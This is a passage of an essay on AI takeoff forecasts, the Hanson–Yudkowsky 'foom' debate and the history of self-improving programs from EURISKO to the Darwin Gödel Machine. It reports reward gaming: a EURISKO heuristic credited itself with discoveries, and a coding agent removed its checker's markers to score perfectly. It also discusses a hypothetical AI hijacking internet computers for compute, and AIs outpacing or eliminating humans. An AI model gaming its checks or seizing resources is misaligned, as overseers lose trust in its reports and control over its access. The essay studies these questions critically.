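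A year later, a list member thought he remembered Yudkowsky predicting a hard takeoff for 2006. He also said that the range given in January 2001 had been 2008 to 2025, but the range in the message of 17 January ended in 2020. Yudkowsky replied on 22 January 2002 that he didn't recall the 2006 prediction but would take the member's word for it. He now gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely.

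Yudkowsky described the 2010 date in *The Plan to Singularity* as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not the most likely date, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast. But the deadline came from his fear of nanotechnology, for which he did give a date. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay about his record, quotes his 1999 guess that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010".

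Others allowed more time. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, told AI researchers that he stood by his earlier range of 2005 to 2030. *The Singularity Is Far*, an essay on Kurzweil's 2005 book, was an early objection to his date in the mid-2040s. It accepts that superintelligent AI might exist a century from now, but considers this less likely than people in such circles commonly supposed.

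| Forecaster | When stated | Prediction | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | No superhuman general intelligence by 2023, though the means may have existed |
| Vinge | 1993, repeated in 2010 | A Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A Singularity around 2021 | Missed |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Open |
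| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology by 2010 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | A seed AI becomes superhuman in 2020 | Missed |
| Goertzel | October 2000 | Webminds rewrite their own code "in a decade or so" | Missed, as the company closed in 2001 |
| Webmind Inc. | By April 2001 | Human-level AI in mid-2002 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | January 2001 | A Singularity in 2008, or by 2020 at the latest | Missed |
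| Yudkowsky | January 2002 | A Singularity between 2005 and 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | June 2002 | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029, and a Singularity follows in the mid-2040s | Neither date has arrived |
| Goertzel | 2015 | Human-level AGI in one to two decades | Open until 2035 |

Voss's prediction that the solution would seem obvious in retrospect had no date, so nobody can score it this way.

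Nearly all the missed dates came from people who intended to build the AI themselves. This is partly because they chose earlier dates, which have already passed. But Yudkowsky made his date about twelve years earlier when he came to believe in his own design, and his original date would have been less wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found in *How We're Predicting AI* that both experts and non-experts most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate fits that pattern, but his 2001 estimate was that AI would arrive much sooner.

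### What a missed date counts against

The failed forecasts count most against the forecasters' judgement. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence and overrated his own insights into AI. The essay is openly a selection of his bad predictions, and its criticism of his technical papers comes from someone who had not read them properly. The January 2001 message is better evidence, because in it Yudkowsky gave his own design as the main reason for expecting the Singularity seven years later, when he had no working program.

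Yudkowsky was 21 at the time, and he asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The January 2002 forecast came three weeks after that period. He has since admitted that he was plainly wrong, and has argued that this was better than avoiding error with a range too wide to fail. He has a point, since clear dates make a forecaster's mistakes easy to see. But according to the essay, the early mistakes he examined in detail concerned the dangers of AI, and he had not written in the same way about overrating his designs.

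A missed forecast is stronger evidence against a design if someone tried to build it. Goertzel's team built Webmind, and it was too slow to teach, which is direct evidence against that version. Nobody implemented Yudkowsky's five levels. The passing of 2020 shows that his description was much further from a program than he had thought, but not that a finished program would have failed. The institute had called its estimate of 2005 to 2020 "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding, but more money would not have supplied the missing algorithms.

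Nobody had built a capable self-improving AI by 2020, so the absence of a takeoff by then doesn't count against the claim that such an AI would take off. Suppose someone in 2002 gave a 50% chance that anybody would build one by 2020, and a 50% chance that it would take off quickly if they did. If the two are independent, the chance of a takeoff by 2020 is 25%. Someone who learned only that no takeoff had happened should lower both estimates to about 33%. But because people also know that nobody built the AI, the first estimate falls to zero and the second stays at 50%.

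For the same reason, the lack of a refutation is not evidence for the claim. Nobody has tested it, and its supporters could keep postponing the predicted date for as long as nobody builds the machine.

In practice, the estimates of when AI would arrive and how fast it would then improve are not quite independent. Anyone who believed in a fast takeoff because Yudkowsky did now has less reason to. Some of his reasons for expecting an early date also supported a fast takeoff. If a mind needs little computing power, someone can build it sooner, and it can also grow quickly on the hardware it already has. The language models that have come closest to general ability needed enormous computing power and data, which weakens both predictions. A fast takeoff is still possible, because an AI that took a lot of computing power to create might find ways to improve itself with less.

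## The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute over one AI outrunning the world

An AI could improve very quickly without leaving everyone else behind if everyone else improved nearly as fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed for years about whether others would keep up. Their argument began in September 1998, during the Extropians list's two-week discussion of Vinge's Singularity, and they resumed it at much greater length in 2008.

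### The 1998 discussion

Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, doubted that superhuman minds would be wholly incomprehensible, since even a butterfly predicts people well enough to avoid them. He also suggested that rapid change could be expected because the world's computers would have more total power than all human brains within a few decades. If they also had good problem-solving methods, their ability to solve problems might grow a thousandfold and then a millionfold.

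Vinge expected faster thinking to bring faster progress, and Hanson checked this against history. Progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster. During the twentieth century computers became vastly faster, yet economic growth hardly changed. Finney replied that there might still be too little computing power to make a difference. Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what mattered, its usual growth would double the economy about every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge.

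Vinge responded on 16 September. He reduced his claim to two statements: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress it brought would be harder to understand than any before. He treated speed as a separate question. If he had to bet, which he called "really foolish", he thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff spread across many small networked devices. The next most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Two scenarios tied for third: enhanced human intelligence, and a gentle takeoff in which people and machines gradually come to act as one large organism.

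Hanson wrote, "O.K. Uncle." As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come when superhumans did, and would not defend his opinions about how fast those changes would happen.

Hanson found a more definite argument in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which described computer speed doubling at ever shorter intervals. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but he couldn't tell whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast computers improved. If everyone's thinking counted, hardware should have improved faster as the world's population tripled after 1930, and it had not. Hanson also considered the possibility that only computer researchers' thinking counted, but he doubted that doubling their number would halve the time computer speed took to double again.

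Yudkowsky replied that the essay's series of doublings was an illustration, not a plausible future. He still believed in the feedback behind it, and said that positive feedback tends to run to extremes. This did not answer Hanson, who had asked how strong the feedback was. Yudkowsky relied instead on confidence in his own work. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

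Damien Sullivan pointed out that chip design already worked as such a loop. He expected computers to take over more of this work, but saw no reason for growth to become explosive rather than stay exponential.

Yudkowsky also posted a summary of the discussion in mock-biblical verse, in which each man interprets the Singularity in terms of his own profession. Hanson, an economist, expects it to proceed "at a rapid but knowable pace", while Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, expects it to tear down the foundations of the world. The summary still described both men fairly ten years later.

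### What they disagreed about in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter in November and December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts, guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and the transcript of a second debate, held in person in 2011.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that growth would be very fast. Hanson saw history as a series of steady growth rates, with sudden jumps to faster ones when humans, farming and industry appeared. If the pattern held, he thought another jump was likely within a century. The jump would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold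 in a year. Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not hold at between a quarter and a half.

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed most over where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, mainly by improving itself inside one project. He called this "foom". Hanson put the chance of it at under 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson expected gains to spread through an economy of many AIs and their owners, who would copy and trade with one another.

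When Hanson summarised the foom as taking a few weeks, Yudkowsky replied that a week only sounds short to a human, since a 2 GHz processor can carry out about a million billion sequential steps in that time. But he also said his argument would work just as well if the foom took two years. Hanson objected that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of. The important question was therefore whether one project could pull ahead faster than others could copy it, buy from it or stop it.

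### Chimpanzees, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky's first piece of evidence was a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the two species share about 95% of their DNA, yet four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. He inferred that evolution had not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and that a few last changes to a mind might make it far more powerful. He called the second inference only a light suggestion, because the human and chimpanzee lines separated long enough ago for many changes to build up.

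In *New report*, his 2013 announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky read the evidence more carefully. The growth of our ancestors' brains suggests that extra size became more and more worthwhile for survival and reproduction, presumably because the brain's wiring improved. It does not directly show how much intelligence extra size adds.

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the human mind has many visible flaws, such as clinging to silly ideas, and that correcting them might speed up the mental part of science a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

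Yudkowsky expected the fastest growth to begin once an AI could do what AI researchers do, which he described as being able to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Extra hardware might help it get there. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and calculates that it will need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more machines, which gives it ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes its self-improvement only ten times as fast, it will need five years instead of fifty.

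Yudkowsky's central argument was about recursion, which he explained with bonds. If an investor spends the interest, the same amount arrives every year and the total received is *y* = *mt*. If the interest is reinvested, earnings are proportional to the amount already held, so d*y*/d*t* = *my* and the total grows exponentially. Once a mind could use its gains to improve itself further, Yudkowsky expected growth either to become much steeper than this or to stop. A gentler rise would require almost exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared hitting it to flying through a "soft-takeoff keyhole".

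A gentle takeoff could happen under a wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky suggested. Suppose an AI's rate of progress rises only with the square root of its current ability, so that d*y*/d*t* = √*y*. An AI that starts at 1 reaches 36 after ten units of time and 121 after twenty. Its growth neither stops nor explodes, and the same is true for any other power between zero and one. Yudkowsky did not think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI, but in that case they can't show that a gentle takeoff is unlikely either.

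Fast growth could be spread across many AIs, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that it would stay concentrated in one. He imagined two AIs with identical source code seeing an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and connects further ideas to it, so neither can simply copy the other's thoughts. Sharing would be harder still between different designs, and every AGI project he knew of had a different one. An AI could easily change its own code but would struggle to sell the change to an AI with a different design.

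He also doubted that many specialised AIs could together do what people do. He compared an AI that could do biology research about as well as a person, but could learn nothing else, to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

### Many small improvements

Hanson opened the debate by imagining a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another and plans to keep the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

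One reason is that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson applied this to minds by separating architecture, a system's most important and least modular features, from content, its many small, modular ones. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content and developers follow common standards, the developers can share that content and no project gets far ahead.

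To outrun the world through architecture alone, an AI would need many major discoveries. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective. Hanson took the whole world to be about ten billion times as capable as one person, so an AI would need 34 such insights to get from one person's level to the world's. It would also start far below one person's level.

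This calculation treats ten billion people as ten billion times as useful as one. Yudkowsky rejected this, writing that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred researchers can do in a hundred years. An AI might therefore need fewer doublings to overtake everyone else at research. It would still need to find several in a row before anyone copied the first. Hanson saw no sign of this in AI research, where people kept reusing a few architectural ideas in systems "starved for content".

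Hanson also thought that winners had come to share more of their gains over time. The first form of life seems to have eliminated all others, whereas the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. A leader gains more if competitors have very unequal resources or if success depends on a few crucial design choices, and less if rivals use the same standards, learn from its work or supply one another.

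This gave him a good answer to the argument about apples. New technologies nearly always begin in many forms, and developers later settle on a few that work. The incompatible designs Yudkowsky had seen at AGI conferences came from that early stage, so they were poor evidence of what AIs would look like once many companies were selling them.

Hanson distrusted concepts invented specially for the distant future and preferred ones that economists had already tested on many familiar cases. Yudkowsky objected that those cases involved only humans. He complained that economic models of AI were full of cheap workers whose brains nobody ever made larger, faster or better designed. He was right that no economic record covers workers who redesign themselves, but he had no such record to support his own forecast either. In 2008 he admitted it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce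 quantitative predictions. By 2013 he was inviting economists to work on the open problems in his report.

Hanson's scenario doesn't necessarily protect people. Yudkowsky argued that AIs could share every improvement among themselves and still leave humans behind, because nobody can install new code in a human brain. The AIs could then agree to get rid of a slow and defenceless group that contributed nothing. Hanson thought this would be difficult, because the AIs would depend on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten them by exterminating a group that the institutions covered.

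### Engelbart's tools

Of the people Hanson knew of, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to building a real UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect, which he defined as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). His team would build computer tools and use them to build better ones.

In 1968 Engelbart gave a demonstration to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. It included the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, e-mail and video conferencing. Hanson thought the conditions for a takeoff could hardly have been better, because Engelbart had understood very early what the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, could do, and he led a skilled team for many years. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson asked what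 odds an observer should have given them of doing so.

The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Other people spread its inventions around the world. Its tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson thought Engelbart's team was held back by the lack of thousands of small improvements that make modern software effective, not by a missing insight. He doubted that the team would have done much better even if Engelbart had travelled through time and seen a demonstration of that software. He asked why the same lack would not hold back a small team of AIs.

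Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools didn't improve the part of the work that mattered. Suppose Engelbart expects easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2%. Most of the work is finding good arguments and sentences, which happens in the brain, and a mouse can't change how the brain works.

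The team also depended on outsiders for most of its technology. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the group 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. The group may as well sell its tools, because it can't get far ahead by keeping them to itself.

Hanson found it hard to believe that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950, especially at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only gains that lead to further gains. Someone who finishes more paperwork may be no better at inventing the next computer.

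Hanson and Yudkowsky could both explain why Engelbart failed, so we can't use his failure to decide which of them was right about AI. Yudkowsky thought a tool that could do research would remove both of Engelbart's obstacles, since it could do the creative work and gradually replace the outside engineers. On Hanson's account, such a tool would still need a vast number of small improvements. Many copies of an AI might supply these, but they would have to replace whole industries, including the one that makes their chips, which is much harder than improving a program in one laboratory.

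### Content, computing power and copying

Hanson was right that AI would need an enormous amount of content. He told Yudkowsky that a clean architecture wouldn't get very far without "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models learn from that heritage. But he also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could create human-level intelligence. He admired Cyc, Lenat's project to give a computer common sense by having people write down facts for it. Language models got much further than Cyc by applying a general learning method to ordinary text, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is the ability to learn many things.

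Yudkowsky did worse on the method and the hardware. He recalled being asked whether he was using neural networks and answering, "I think emphatically not." He suspected that a desktop computer of 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a person. Developers instead made the most progress with huge neural networks trained in data centres full of specialised chips.

Few organisations can afford so much computing power, which gives the richest ones the kind of advantage Hanson had listed. But even they buy chips and equipment from companies that also supply their rivals, and a very large data centre is hard to hide.

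Yudkowsky's comparison with toasters has held up well, since the same language model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a medical test. But later developments have gone against his argument that AIs would struggle to share what they learn. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and their competitors adopted it. Developers can also train one model on another model's answers. This works even though the two store the concept of an apple differently, because both can use human language. As Hanson expected, the field settled on similar designs, which made copying easier.

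By October 2026 several companies had models of broadly similar ability, and no project had outrun the rest of the world. Even companies that keep their methods secret have had trouble staying ahead. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download. But the best downloadable models have generally remained behind the best private ones, so copying takes time. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the leader's real advantage larger than it looks.

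This is good evidence for Hanson about the period before AIs do most AI research. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, when Yudkowsky expected the real foom. In 2008 he allowed for something like today's language models, where programmers with only partial insight would push a mind fairly smoothly towards average human ability, and it would already use so much hardware that adding more could not set off a takeoff. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. But he ruled out programmers pushing such a mind past the level of a very smart human and seeing it keep improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion, and that prediction is still unresolved.

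Even if rivals keep copying the leader, a short delay could give it a decisive lead. Suppose the second-best developer is always four months behind. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 26% ahead. If it doubles every month, the slower of the rates Hanson expected for the economy, the leader is 16 times ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is more than 100,000 times ahead. For Hanson to be right, copying has to speed up as growth does. It might, since the rivals would have AIs to help them too, but copying would be harder if the leader followed UberTool's plan and kept its best tools to itself.

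## What self-modifying programs have achieved

When Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing in 2008 about a machine that nobody had built, researchers had already been writing self-modifying programs for decades. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts such programs into three levels. Programs at the lowest level change their code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do to evade detection. The other two levels are weak self-improvement, in which the process that makes the improvements stays fixed, and strong self-improvement, in which that process improves too. Yampolskiy expected the gains from weak self-improvement to shrink once a program had made the easy ones, but thought a program of the strong kind might replace its whole method several times. He knew of no working software of the strong kind in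 2015.

Yampolskiy did not count extra hardware as strong self-improvement. An AI that buys more memory may work better, but it would have to design a faster kind of memory to show that it had become better at improving itself. He also wrote that it is hard to tell whether a general AI has improved, because a new version may be better in one area and worse in another. Every self-modifying program therefore needs some test for deciding which changes to keep.

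### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO to repair an earlier program called AM. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic said that if a concept has few examples, AM should try a more general version of it. AM arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers by changing and combining its concepts. After about 200 discoveries, it began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

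Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets didn't suit the new subjects AM had reached, and AM couldn't write new ones. In EURISKO, which he began in 1976, he stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so heuristics could examine and change one another.

The first results were terrible. Lenat explained why in *EURISKO*, a 1983 journal paper. AM had worked by changing short pieces of LISP, the programming language he used. LISP is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful definition. But the "if" part or the "then" part of a heuristic could be more than a page of code, and small changes to a page of code usually ruin it. Leitl had the same worry about evolving software.

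Lenat divided the heuristics into dozens of small labelled slots, such as one for what a rule prints when it finishes. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and many of the changed heuristics now worked. EURISKO also invented new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

Lenat gave an example of one full cycle:

1. A heuristic had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended trying to generalise anything with such a record.
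2. EURISKO made a new version of the successful heuristic. The original checked whether several conditions held together before it claimed to be relevant. The new version needed only one of them.
3. The new version claimed to be relevant much more often, but it was no more often of any use.
4. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. It followed each rule only some of the time and recorded the results. It ended up keeping two of them, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

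This cycle made EURISKO very slightly better at changing heuristics. That goes beyond weak self-improvement, because EURISKO had improved the process it used to improve itself.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO became famous for winning the Traveller fleet tournament, a war game. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet of up to 100 ships, with about 50 choices to make for each ship. Lenat, who had never played, entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships.

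EURISKO varied the fleet and simulated a battle between two versions. It then wrote several rules that could explain why one had won, and checked them against records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. The surviving rules guided the next round of changes. According to Johnson, EURISKO ran about 10,000 battles, each lasting two to thirty minutes.

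Most players entered the 1981 tournament with about twenty ships that each carried one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about fifteen ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost five. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and its opponent had one. The fleet also included a tiny, fast ship that ordinary weapons couldn't hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its fleet in a simulation.

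The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he withdrew.

Two wins under different rules are good evidence that EURISKO could find designs that experienced players had missed. But Lenat acknowledged that it had found loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The game suited this kind of search because EURISKO could simulate a battle and determine the winner with little computation. Lenat warned that a program that learns from a simulator cannot get beyond the knowledge its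 builders put into it.

Lenat also took part in the selection. He usually ran EURISKO overnight and read the results in the morning, then deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. He thought EURISKO would have corrected its own mistakes eventually, but only after wasting "inordinate amounts of time".

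The 60% is Lenat's own estimate, and he reported no run in which he left the heuristics alone. He did not publish the program's code, so other researchers couldn't test how it performed without him. His involvement matters more for self-improvement than for the tournament, because if a person decides which heuristics survive, some of the program's progress in learning how to learn comes from that person's judgement.

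### The rule that took the credit

EURISKO scored each heuristic's worth, up to about 1,000. One of the first heuristics it created soon reached 999, but Lenat and his colleagues could not see what made it so useful. They eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could modify any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it. A program that can rewrite its own test may be able to raise its score more easily by changing the test than by doing better work, so someone has to protect the test, which also prevents the program from improving it.

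Under another heuristic, all heuristics created by the machine were terrible and should be deleted. EURISKO happened to delete that heuristic among the first, which ended the problem.

EURISKO had less success modifying its own code. It had descriptions of about half of its own functions, from which it learned that a fast test for whether two things are identical could sometimes replace a slower, more general one. This substitution occasionally improved the program, but most of the time it caused errors. Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop in a form that EURISKO could edit, and he wrote that this "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed its limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Yudkowsky's seed AI would have needed to be good at making this kind of change.

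### Why EURISKO stopped

EURISKO's results were uneven outside the game. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 that Lenat agreed were interesting. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory. It did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. It found a simple device that carries out two logical operations at once.

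Lenat's explanation of these limits changed over time. In 1983 he thought mathematicians had already found most of what a program like EURISKO could discover in their subject, and that his representation of the mathematics might be too rigid. He stressed that a discovery program must keep adapting its representation so that small changes to the code continue to produce meaningful ideas. Haase (1987) drew the same lesson from EURISKO in *Discovery Systems*, and noted that AM had not led to the automated super-mathematicians it seemed to promise.

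By 1987 Lenat had a different explanation. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, written with Edward Feigenbaum, he said he had expected the limit to be computing time and had hoped it would be the need for new representations. He now thought that AM and EURISKO had started with too little knowledge, like a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a bigger fire. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat argued that people mostly learn things close to what they already know, so a program that knows little learns slowly.

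This is why Lenat moved on to Cyc, the hand-built store of everyday facts that Hanson admired. He hoped it would eventually know enough to learn mostly by itself, and expected it to reach that point around the end of 1994, but it did not. Cyc was his best attempt to test his explanation of why EURISKO stopped, and it gave that explanation no support. The failure doesn't refute the explanation either, because Cyc may still have had too little knowledge, or the wrong kind.

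### Changing only what one can prove

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter test in 2003. His Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its code, the known facts about its environment, and the utility it is designed to maximise.

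The proof must show that switching to the new code now will bring more expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. A rewrite that helps a little but would prevent a better one later therefore fails the test. The machine may also replace its proof searcher, so in theory it can improve its method of finding improvements.

No one can run the search on a useful scale. If the machine writes its proofs with ten different symbols, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible strings of 50 symbols, and a computer that checked a trillion every second would need more than 10<sup>30</sup> years to check them all. A proof about a whole program would be far longer than 50 symbols. Yampolskiy described this kind of search as optimal in theory but not feasible in practice. A more efficient search could skip most of the useless strings, but somebody would first have to invent it, or the machine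 would have to find it using the slow search.

Many good changes also can't be proved good, however long the machine searches. Whether a new learning method will work on real photographs, for example, depends on what photographs are like, and the axioms don't contain that information. EURISKO learned that its tiny ship was useful when one survived. A Gödel machine would need axioms that let it prove such a ship useful, and if it found no proof, it would keep its original program.

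### Trusting a successor

Even a machine with unlimited time would have trouble approving a successor that reasons in the same way. Suppose the successor will take an action only if it has proved the action safe. The present machine has to approve the successor before knowing which actions will come up. The natural argument for approval would be that anything the successor proves is true, so whatever it does will be safe.

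The second step is the problem. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if a formal system able to do basic arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. If a machine could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2 is true". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 1 = 2. So a machine whose reasoning is consistent cannot prove that everything it proves is true, nor can it prove this about a successor with the same reasoning.

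The designers could give the first machine an extra axiom stating that its successor's proofs are reliable. The successor would have to lack that axiom, or the problem would return. If the first machine starts with ten such axioms and each generation uses one up in approving the next, none are left after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

The obstacle still allows some changes. A machine that doesn't assume all its proofs are reliable might still prove that a new sorting routine gives the same answers in less time. The obstacle also doesn't stop a machine that accepts good evidence in place of proof, as people do when they trust their colleagues' reasoning, and their own, without having proved it sound. It is serious for Yudkowsky's institute, which wanted a guarantee that an AI's goals would survive any number of rewrites.

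### Programs that rewrite the code around a language model

Recent systems have given up proof and returned to testing, as EURISKO did. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort them by what they change:

- the instructions and text that the model works from
- a store of memories or skills
- the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training
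- the "scaffolding", which is the ordinary code that gives the model tools and tells it how to proceed

In Self-Refine, a system of the first kind, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. The answers stop improving after a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models often can't correct their own reasoning without outside information, and that their answers may get worse when they try. Asking the same model for another opinion is therefore a poor way to test whether a change is an improvement.

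The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia introduced in 2025, changes the scaffolding. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each of which consists of the same language model with different code around it. It works as follows:

1. The system picks an agent from the archive.
2. The agent's code and the records of its failed tasks suggest a change, such as a better tool for editing files, and the agent makes that change to its own code.
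3. The system tests the new agent on a set of programming problems.
4. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later change may build on it.

The agents got better at the programming problems while the language model's weights stayed the same. An agent that programs better might also be better at improving itself, since changing its own code is a programming task. The researchers tested this by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved less than the full system, which is evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

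People still chose the problems and wrote the tests. In one experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming that they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code looked for. Lenat had run into the same problem more than forty years earlier.

Two successors changed how the system chooses among agents. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how good an agent's descendants will be. Suppose agent A solves 40% of the problems and its descendants average 38%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 45%. The Huxley Gödel Machine would favor B, whereas a system that compared only the agents' own scores would build on A. Unusually, it selects directly for the ability to produce better agents, which is what matters for strong self-improvement.

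The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, also changes the evaluators. They evolve together with the agents in limited stretches, so that the standard doesn't shift constantly. This might keep the agents from exhausting a fixed test, but a changing evaluator may come to reward the wrong thing, a danger that Lenat removed with his protected code.

### Speeding up training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs that people give it. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes to the code, an automatic test scores each result, and the best versions become the starting point for more suggestions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists faster methods of multiplying matrices and improvements to production chip circuits among AlphaEvolve's results.

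One of the programs AlphaEvolve made faster was part of the software for training Gemini, so a Gemini model helped speed up the training of its successors. AlphaEvolve did not change the weights of the models it was using, and the faster code shortened training without changing what a model learned.

How much this adds to the feedback depends on the size of the gain. If an improvement cuts a 100-day training run to 99 days, the next model is ready one day earlier. That model then has to find another saving at least as large, in software where AlphaEvolve has already found an easy one. A series of such savings would be useful to Google, but it would end, as the optimising compiler's did, unless later models were also much better at finding savings.

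In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released autoresearch, a small project that applies the same idea to a single experiment. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for a few minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the edit only if the result is better. It can repeat this all night without supervision.

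Each run produces new weights for the small model, but the agent's own weights don't change, and the small model never takes over the agent's job. The same agent designs every experiment, though later ones may start from better training code. Such short tests are also limited evidence, because a change that helps a small model in a few minutes may do nothing for a large one that trains for months.

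### How close they came to strong self-improvement

The programs differ most in whether a gain also improves whatever finds the next gain:

| Program | Language model's weights | Does a gain improve the improver? |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | No language model | Slightly, when it found better rules for changing heuristics |
| Gödel machine | No language model | Yes in theory, but nobody can run the search on a useful scale |
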